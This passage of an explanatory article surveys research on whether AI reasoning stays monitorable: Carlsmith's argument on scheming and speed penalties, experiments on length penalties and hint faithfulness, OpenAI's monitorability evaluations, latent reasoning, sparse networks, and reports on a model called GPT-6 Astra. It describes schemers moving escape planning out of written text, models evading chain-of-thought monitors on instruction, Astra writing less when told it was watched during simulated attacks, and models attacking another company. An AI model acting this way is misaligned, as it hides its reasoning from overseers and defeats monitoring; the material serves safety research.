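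Carlsmith roughly compares the two effects. Suppose a network can perform 10,000 successive steps for each input, and the decision to behave well takes ten of them. Scheming then uses 0.1% of the computation. To estimate the benefit of a simpler goal, he supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total.

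On these figures, the extra computation is a thousand times as large as the saving in parameters. The saving may be even smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to appear honest. Carlsmith estimates that directing a model toward one concept it already has, rather than another, might take about 50 extra parameters.

The comparison assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much as the same percentage of parameters, which may not be true. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, and it may not apply to models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with other work or store the decision to behave well. He also thinks both effects may be too small to matter unless training selects very precisely for reward. They might matter more early in training, when a model has less ability to spare.

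If speed does count against schemers, developers could try to strengthen the effect by limiting computation or putting models under time pressure. Carlsmith also mentions forcing models to plan in text that people can read, instead of internally. A length penalty encourages internal planning, because it penalises only the written kind. The argument for penalising computation to discourage scheming therefore doesn't support a penalty on tokens alone.

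Carlsmith warns that strict limits could make models less capable. He also reports a more pessimistic view from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who thinks larger models favour simplicity because they give simple procedures more computation. Hubinger points to experiments in which the smallest model that fits its training data performs worst on new data, which suggests that favouring speed could hurt performance. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objects that current models don't fit their training data, so that result may not apply to them.

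Korbak and colleagues later argued that if looking for a chance to escape takes a long series of steps, a transformer has to write some of them down, where a monitor may see them. Suppose a schemer writes 20 tokens of this planning in each response, and the length penalty is 0.001 per token. A model that doesn't scheme avoids a penalty of 0.02 per response. But if the planning is simple enough to do internally, a schemer that stops writing it down avoids the same penalty. Carlsmith notes that training might also store in the model's parameters the conclusion that good behaviour is in its interest, so that the model no longer has to work it out. The length penalty favours all three changes equally, although only the first removes the scheming.

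## Experiments on length penalties in training

If length penalties make AI systems harder to read, a model trained with one should be harder to read than a copy trained without it. Researchers have tested this on small language models. Some found that a penalty made the chain of thought less informative, while others found no consistent effect or an improvement. The studies used different penalties and measured different things, and some had no copy trained without a penalty for comparison.

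### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers measure whether a chain of thought is easy to follow (legibility), whether it reflects what led the model to its answer (faithfulness) and whether a monitor can use it to predict the model's behaviour (monitorability).

Suppose a model answers C because the prompt hinted at C. An explanation that argues clearly for C but omits the hint is legible but unfaithful. If the explanation mentions using the hint but has nonsense words scattered through it, it is faithful but hard to read. The model might also write that a professor favours C and that it will ignore this, then answer C anyway. That misstates its reasons, but a monitor may still guess that the hint mattered. Guan and colleagues argue that overseers should care most about monitorability, because they usually need to detect particular things, such as whether a model will cause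 harm, and can often do so without a fully faithful account.

Researchers often measure legibility by asking another language model to grade the text. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a 2025 project from the SPAR research programme, used a grader that gave a score from 0 to 100 for grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and suitable length. Because length counts towards that score, a length penalty could change it even if every sentence stayed equally clear. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead gives the first part of a chain of thought to a weaker model and tests whether it can finish the problem. Text that reads smoothly but skips steps does badly on this measure.

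A common test of faithfulness uses hints. The experimenter asks multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option, then selects the cases where the hint makes the model switch to that option. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* also uses hints, but its score counts both a monitor's misses and its false alarms. If the monitor flags 80% of the answers that depended on a hint and clears 70% of those that didn't, the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A monitor that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none of those that didn't depend on a hint.

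### Separating the penalty from the rest of training

Reinforcement learning can change a chain of thought even without a length penalty. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, two models were trained on maths problems with rewards only for accuracy and correct format, and their monitorability rose by an average of 0.11 at its peak in the first 300 steps. Comparing a penalised model with the same model before training therefore doesn't separate the effects of the penalty from those of the rest of the training. The control should be a copy trained on the same problems for the same number of steps, with the penalty set to zero.

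Arora and Zanette found that training shortened responses to maths problems even when α, the strength of their length penalty, was 0. The software they used divided each response's contribution to the training objective by its length. When they removed that division, training without a penalty no longer changed response length.

The models should also be equally accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reports that when developers control reasoning length, accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, so a strong penalty can make a model worse at its task. Its chain of thought may then look less informative because the model is reasoning badly, even if the model hides none of its reasoning.

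A change in ability can also alter which answers count in the hint test. Suppose a model acknowledges 70% of the hints it follows on easy questions and 40% of those it follows on hard ones. If half of the hints it follows are on easy questions, its score is 55%. A less accurate model might follow more hints on hard questions, so that only a fifth are on easy ones. Its score would then be 46%, even with the same acknowledgement rate on each type of question.

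### Do penalised models still acknowledge hints?

Arora and Zanette report a decline in faithfulness. They took a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and trained it for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. They then tested it on about 5,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which covers many subjects, with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They counted a chain of thought as faithful if it contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor".

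| Model | Share of followed hints that it mentioned |
|---|---|
| Before training with the penalty | 62.2% |
| After training, α = 0.05 | 58.3% |
| After training, α = 0.1 | 48.0% |
| After training, α = 0.2 | 51.8% |
| After training, α = 0.4 | 51.5% |
| Comparable model without reasoning training | 30.1% |

All four penalised models mentioned the hint less often than the original, but the score didn't fall steadily as the penalty grew. The comparison lacks a model trained with α = 0, so part of the decline could come from the extra maths training. Arora and Zanette point out that even the lowest-scoring penalised model scored well above the model without reasoning training.

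Two researchers later tested the same models again. When they counted any mention of the hint, they got similar results for all but one model. They then used a stricter criterion, under which the chain of thought had to present the hint as a reason for the answer. A model that wrote "the professor says D, but I should work it out myself" no longer counted as faithful. On this criterion, faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty. The position of the hint within the prompt also affected the scores considerably.

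They also trained two other models, Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using Arora and Zanette's reward formula and 2,400 of their maths problems, and included a copy with α = 0. Faithfulness again rose with the penalty, roughly in proportion to how much shorter the responses became. Short responses tend to be more faithful, but this accounted for only part of the increase. For Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained after they allowed for the change in length, and they could not explain the rest.

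Their check on accuracy was less precise. They tested each saved version of the model once on each of the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and saw no decline. With so few problems, the standard error at an accuracy near 65% is almost nine percentage points, so the test would probably miss a loss of a few points.

In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues (2025) controlled for accuracy and found that length penalties had no consistent effect on monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites their work among the evidence that training a model directly against a monitor can make it harder to monitor. Their experiments could therefore detect a decline in monitorability when training gave the model an incentive to mislead the monitor.

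### Shortcuts and refusals

A length penalty can also affect what a model does for its user. The two researchers asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained one. The original model found the mistake in 94% of attempts by checking the text word by word. After training with α = 0.4, the model succeeded in 84%. In half of the failures, it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and concluded that there were no mistakes. It went back to checking each word when they asked it to work step by step. In this test they compared the trained model with the original, not with a copy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the shortcut.

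The next experiment included such a copy. Models had to move one function out of a larger piece of code and return the complete result. The most compressed model often made the necessary change but left out later code that needed no editing. Its performance recovered when the code was rearranged so that a later part needed editing.

Another language model could not detect from the chain of thought that the code would be incomplete. The omission is a small-scale version of the problem that critics of length penalties predict, because the model's behaviour changed with no sign of it in the written reasoning. But the effect appeared in just two coding tasks, and the model still made all the important changes.

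The same researchers also tested the models on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. Penalised models refused bluntly more often and with an explanation less often, but the overall refusal rate changed little. On 100 ordinary user requests, the researchers found no clear difference in confusion, unfounded claims or tone between the penalised model and the unpenalised copy. They concluded that the length penalty had no critically bad side effects, although it made shortcuts more common.

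In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger change in refusals. They tested versions of Qwen3-8B trained with L1, a method that rewards a model for keeping to a length given in the prompt. L1-Exact aims for that length, and L1-Max treats it as an upper limit. The table also includes the original model, given an instruction to be concise but no extra training.

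| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful multi-step tasks completed | Accuracy on multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% |
| L1-Exact | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% |
| L1-Max | 58.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Instruction to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% |

L1 made the model less safe on both tests, although the model's accuracy on multilingual questions rose. Zeng and colleagues did not compare it with a copy given similar training without a length target. They cite earlier findings that even harmless additional training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, so the length target may not have caused the whole drop. On two smaller models, L1 lowered the share of safe responses by less than two percentage points.

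They also trained Qwen3-8B with a method designed to preserve its safety behaviour. The share of safe responses fell only to 65.0%, and the model's reasoning on reasoning benchmarks became 19.3% shorter. These tests don't measure readability, but they show that a developer who checks only accuracy and length can miss a change in safety.

### Does shorter reasoning become a private shorthand?

A model under pressure to save tokens might develop a notation that helps it solve problems but means little to a reader. The SPAR researchers tried to produce such a notation and failed. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette used on maths problems, and gave it a token budget in each prompt. The reward fell as the response's length moved further above or below the budget.

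In one run, the budget was 10 tokens for some problems and 500 for others. After 8,000 examples, the model had become briefer but still used about 270 tokens when the budget was 10. It answered 86.5% of those problems correctly, compared with 88.8% when the budget was 500.

In a longer run, every problem had a budget of 50 tokens. By the end, the model had learned to match that length exactly, but mostly with short statements that didn't solve the problem.

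The researchers then tried lowering the budget gradually and allowing a margin around it. The average response fell to about 180 tokens, but accuracy dropped from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was generally legible, though not always coherent. The model often listed the steps in its chain of thought and did the calculations in the answer that followed, so someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed them.

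These results may reflect what the model could discover by trial and error, since a model that never tries a useful shorthand can't be rewarded for one. *ORION* (2025) describes an approach that removes this obstacle. Developers first show a model examples of reasoning in a compact symbolic language, then reward shorter correct answers. Learning from the examples alone reduced performance substantially.

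Ordinary language can still leave out steps that readers need. Roytburg and colleagues compared more than 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. Longer chains tended to give weaker models more help, with a correlation of 0.68. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and fairly concise, but its chains ranked eleventh in how much they helped.

On maths problems, chains that helped weaker models also tended to be easier for those models to check. On graduate science questions, this relationship disappeared after Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They suggest that a weak monitor can check a calculation from the text but can't check a scientific claim without knowing the facts. The 12 models differ in size, design and training as well as in the length of their chains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a length penalty.

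### Problems that arise without a penalty

Some changes that critics might attribute to length penalties also occur without them. The SPAR researchers produced strange text most reliably by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable text. Its responses gradually filled with fragments of code and words from other languages. It still wrote out its reasoning in plain English between the fragments, and its accuracy on school maths problems held steady or improved.

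They also rewarded models for departing from the original model's word probabilities, which training commonly penalizes. The models often reasoned normally and then added long runs of repeated symbols. At a low temperature of 0.3, the models' output often stayed legible to the end of training.

Strange text may still help a model reason. The SPAR researchers cite an experiment from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), which used illegible text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced in ordinary use. When Jose removed the illegible parts and had the model continue from what was left, its accuracy fell considerably. Accuracy may instead have fallen because the edited text was unlike anything the model would normally write.

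Pressure to write more can also produce nonsense. A reader of *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* described training Qwen3-4B to forecast events. The model's reasoning had been getting shorter on this task, and the reader added a penalty for straying from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens produced normal text, 1,000 produced strange text and 1,600 produced gibberish. The reader had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests a model may fill space with nonsense when it has nothing useful to add.

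Monitorability can also decline without a length penalty. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, the gain from maths training peaked early and had fallen by an average of 0.04 by 800 steps. Training on science questions lowered Qwen3-4B's monitorability on coding questions. Models gained most from varied training data and from tasks that required following detailed instructions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 0.39 after training on easy maths problems but only 0.21 after training on hard ones.

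The same model also became less monitorable when it could write longer responses during training:

| Maximum response length in training | Maths | Code | Average over four subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Unlike a penalty on every token, a maximum length doesn't reward a model for shortening a response that already fits. The models with higher limits were also slightly more accurate, so they differed in more than monitorability. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more text always helps a monitor.

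### Why the results conflict

The choice of measure can reverse a result, as the two hint criteria did for Arora and Zanette's models. Hint tests are also limited because a model may become more likely to mention the hint without relying more on its written reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that scores tended to rise as models attended more to the prompt, which contains the hint, and to fall as their answers attended more to the chain of thought.

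"Length penalty" also covers several kinds of reward, and a result for one may not hold for another. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties that are more lenient on long responses, penalties that developers adjust as accuracy changes, and rewards for matching a target length. Under Arora and Zanette's formula, a wrong answer earns no reward, however short it is. The SPAR budget also penalised correct answers for small departures from the target, and accuracy collapsed in the longer runs.

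The strength of the penalty also matters. The two researchers who found an improvement cut Qwen3-4B's responses to about 15% of their original length and couldn't shorten them further without damaging the model's abilities. In their data, faithfulness was highest at an intermediate length, and they note that a stronger penalty might reduce it by pushing responses below that length.

Nearly all the training used maths problems, which seldom give a model anything to conceal when it solves them correctly. The penalty could teach a model to stop repeating calculations, but not to hide a forbidden shortcut, because the problems offered none. The experimenters then tested the models on hints, which hadn't appeared in training. A fuller test would train models on tasks with exploitable flaws, and compare penalised and unpenalised copies that exploit the flaws equally often.

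### What this implies for frontier models

The training experiments with published details trained models of at most eight billion parameters, usually for a few hundred steps or fewer. In the SPAR runs, a model in this size range lost the ability to solve problems before it found a shorthand. That small models did not develop hidden but effective reasoning is weak evidence about the largest models, which may be able to do more of their reasoning internally.

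The SPAR researchers write that many frontier models are now trained with token budgets, and they find it somewhat reassuring that their own experiments failed to produce illegible reasoning. They add that larger models or better reward functions might produce it. Outsiders can't easily check frontier models for it, because several leading developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their comparison for this reason.

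The experiments are evidence against the claim that any length penalty makes a model opaque. They also give developers who use such a penalty a reason to test for weaker refusals and for shortcuts the model doesn't disclose, since accuracy checks can miss both. A developer could estimate the penalty's effect on a frontier model by training a second copy without it and comparing the two at equal accuracy, using the full chains of thought that outsiders can't see.

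## What readable reasoning costs in deployment

A developer can also get more readable reasoning without changing the training reward, by letting a model write for longer or deploying a different model. Both usually take more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study by Guan and colleagues, measured what a developer gains from that extra computing power.

### How OpenAI measured monitorability

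OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 task environments. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of evaluation:

- **Intervention:** the experimenters change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
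- **Outcome-property:** the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model's code cheats its tests.

The score counts both misses and false alarms, as in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*.

In almost every environment, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, although scores were very low in one environment that tests whether a model's reasoning reveals an attempt to please the user. Models that wrote more were generally easier to monitor.

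In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability changed little, rising in the early steps and then staying roughly level. OpenAI notes that these are only two data points and doesn't rule out a decline in much larger runs. It also lists limits on reasoning length among the ways reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability.

The researchers studied model size by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred. They gave each model the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning internally. A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

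### The monitorability tax

OpenAI calls the price of choosing the smaller model a monitorability tax. The tax can take the form of extra compute or of lower capability, depending on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose a developer can choose among these options:

| Option | Compute per token | Tokens | Total compute | Tasks solved | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 70% | 0.55 |
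| Large model, longer reasoning | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 74% | 0.62 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.75 |

A developer can switch from the large model with brief reasoning to the small model and solve as many tasks, but with twice the total compute. If compute is fixed at 10,000 units, choosing the small model lowers capability by four percentage points. In OpenAI's own comparison, this second tradeoff was "slightly reduced capabilities for far more monitorability".

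These comparisons leave out the user's waiting time, which could matter if the small model has to write ten times as many tokens. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model's monitorability noticeably departed from the pattern of the others. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

The monitor also needs compute. Monitors did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning helped more when they could read the monitored model's chain of thought.

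Questioning the model afterwards takes less compute. OpenAI's researchers kept the original reasoning in the model's context and asked questions like "Did you do something sketchy?" This made the model easier to monitor, especially when it had reasoned briefly at first. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply, without the reasoning behind it. A developer can save such questions for suspicious cases. If a follow-up takes 1,000 tokens and 1% of responses need one, follow-ups add an average of ten tokens per response. OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary.

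### Reasoning in internal states

Latent reasoning feeds internal states back into the network in place of written tokens. Each state still takes a pass through the network, so this saves compute only if the model needs fewer states than tokens.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, studied two methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, that use six states for every problem. On a test of school maths, the written solutions averaged 3.3 calculation steps. If each step takes ten tokens, six states replace about 33 tokens, shortening the reasoning by roughly four-fifths. Written reasoning on harder tasks can take thousands of tokens, but the experiments didn't test whether a few states could replace those.

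The saving came with somewhat lower accuracy in maths. The latent models solved about 56% of the problems, compared with 62% for a model that wrote out its steps and 26% for one that answered immediately. On commonsense questions, the model that answered immediately did best.

To compare how easy the models were to monitor, Ferreira and colleagues used a hint test in which the hint was always the correct answer. The original models differed widely in how much they used hints, so the researchers trained all of them further to use hints.

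In maths, the written steps often revealed that the model had relied on the hint. Answers that depended on the hint contradicted the last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% for other answers. One model, for example, calculated 80 and then answered 60. On commonsense questions, the model could write plausible support for whatever the hint suggested. Only 26% of the hint-dependent answers there didn't match the reasoning, and reading the reasoning gave the monitor no advantage over reading the answer alone.

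Latent reasoning leaves no text, but a technique called the logit lens can translate the model's internal states into the words they most resemble. In maths, a monitor that read these translations did about as well as one that read written steps, but on commonsense questions the translations were mostly unreadable fragments. The best monitor in most cases was a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's internal states while it produced the answer and detect whether it was relying on hints. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written.

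The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar questions. The table gives the probability that a probe ranked a random hint-dependent answer above a random hint-independent one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model's reasoning | New maths problems | New questions about social situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.85 | 0.53 |

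SIM-CoT also trains a decoder to turn each state back into a written step, but this closer supervision didn't make the model easier to monitor. On the social questions, flagging every SIM-CoT answer that matched the hint would have scored 0.63, better than the probe.

All these results come from a single billion-parameter model that the researchers had taught to rely on hints. A probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect, while someone reading a written chain may notice a problem nobody thought to look for. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether internal states would still reveal reliance on hints after reinforcement learning.

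A related design may already be in commercial use. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, in which information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. He cites studies in which such models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Ferreira and colleagues did not test recurrent depth, so their findings may not apply to it.

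### Networks with few connections

Another way to make a model more transparent is to simplify the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, which set the strength of connections between parts of the network, and changed the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

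They then looked for the smallest part of each model, called a circuit, that could still do a given task when they replaced the activity of everything outside it with a fixed average. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit decides whether a string in Python should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 components and nine connections:

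1. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened the string.
2. Another neuron records which kind of mark it was.
3. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string.

Understanding a circuit can help researchers predict a model's mistakes before it makes them. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

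Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Researchers took about a day to interpret each of three circuits by hand. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the approach is unlikely ever to match the ability of frontier models.

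They suggest two less expensive uses. A developer could study small sparse models for patterns that also occur in large dense ones, or train a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later supported the claim that sparse models are easier to read. It found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained one by one, which isn't true of dense models.

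Sparse models reverse the conflict between cost and transparency that critics of length penalties describe. A sparse network is more readable than a dense one of the same ability, and it is simpler if complexity is measured by the number of nonzero weights, but far more complex if it is measured by compute. A developer who pays for compute therefore has no reason to choose the sparse model unless someone values being able to read it.

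### What developers report

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. When the researchers compared chains of similar length, the gap between the two models mostly closed for longer chains. It remained in two environments. In one of them, a patient's opinion influenced the model's answer, but the chain gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion.

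A length penalty could shorten chains in this way, but so could a greater ability to reason without writing. OpenAI reports a large increase in that ability. The table includes a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, which measured, in minutes, the difficulty of the maths problems each model could solve without a chain of thought.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths solved without writing | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
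| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed an instruction about their content or style | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor caught from the chain, after an instruction to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much control over what it writes. The company is fairly confident that training didn't directly reward or penalise the content of the chains to any significant extent, and quite confident that architecture changes aren't responsible. The increase in control was correlated with the increase in what Astra can do without writing.

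Astra could not hide reasoning that it needed to write down. When the researchers asked it to secretly solve a hard maths problem during a programming task, a monitor with access to everything always detected the attempt. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about tasks that require written steps.

In response, OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitor checks both the model's reasoning and its actions. OpenAI considers the model's good behaviour the main protection. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, a model can also receive fewer flags because it leaves less evidence, so a fall in monitorability makes this figure harder to interpret.

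OpenAI says it won't let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit unless it finds other ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It is also looking into monitors that read internal states.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind researchers published a prompt that any capable language model can use to grade the legibility and coverage of a chain of thought. The prompt is meant to help developers track how design decisions affect monitorability. It measures how readable a model's reasoning is by default, so the researchers recommend separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

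### Who pays and who benefits

The developer pays for longer reasoning and for monitors, and its customers may face higher prices or slower answers as a result. The benefits also reach third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company, Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. Hugging Face had an interest in those chains being readable but no say in how much OpenAI spent on them.

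Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 100,000 responses, and each undetected case causes $10,000 of damage. Longer reasoning costs one cent more per response and raises the share of cases that a monitor catches in time from 60% to 80%. This prevents an average of two cents of damage per response, which is more than it costs. But if the developer bears only 40% of the damage, spending one cent saves it only 0.8 cents, so it will choose the shorter reasoning. As with readable programs in game theory, the owner pays for transparency only if it receives enough of the benefit.

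Competition can encourage or discourage readable reasoning. Customers who refuse to use a model they can't monitor give its developer a reason to keep its reasoning readable, but Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models. Several safety experts told him that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep reasoning from outsiders, because rivals can train their own models on it. A developer can hide the text from users and still read it internally, but then only the developer can check it.

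A rule that applied to every developer would stop any of them from gaining a cost advantage by cutting back on readable reasoning, though it wouldn't remove the cost. A rule that made developers pay for all the damage would also change the calculation in the example, since the developer would then save two cents for each cent spent. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* mentions that the ability to observe a model's behaviour is already critical under some regulations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, which he thinks will need careful technical specifications and political will.

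Such a standard would need a test that models can't easily game. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could make itself harder to monitor when asked, but not easier, which is some reassurance that a model couldn't inflate its score on demand. A model could still pass by reasoning openly during the test and less openly in deployment. When OpenAI told Astra during a simulated attack that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less there, and in some successful attacks it wrote nothing.
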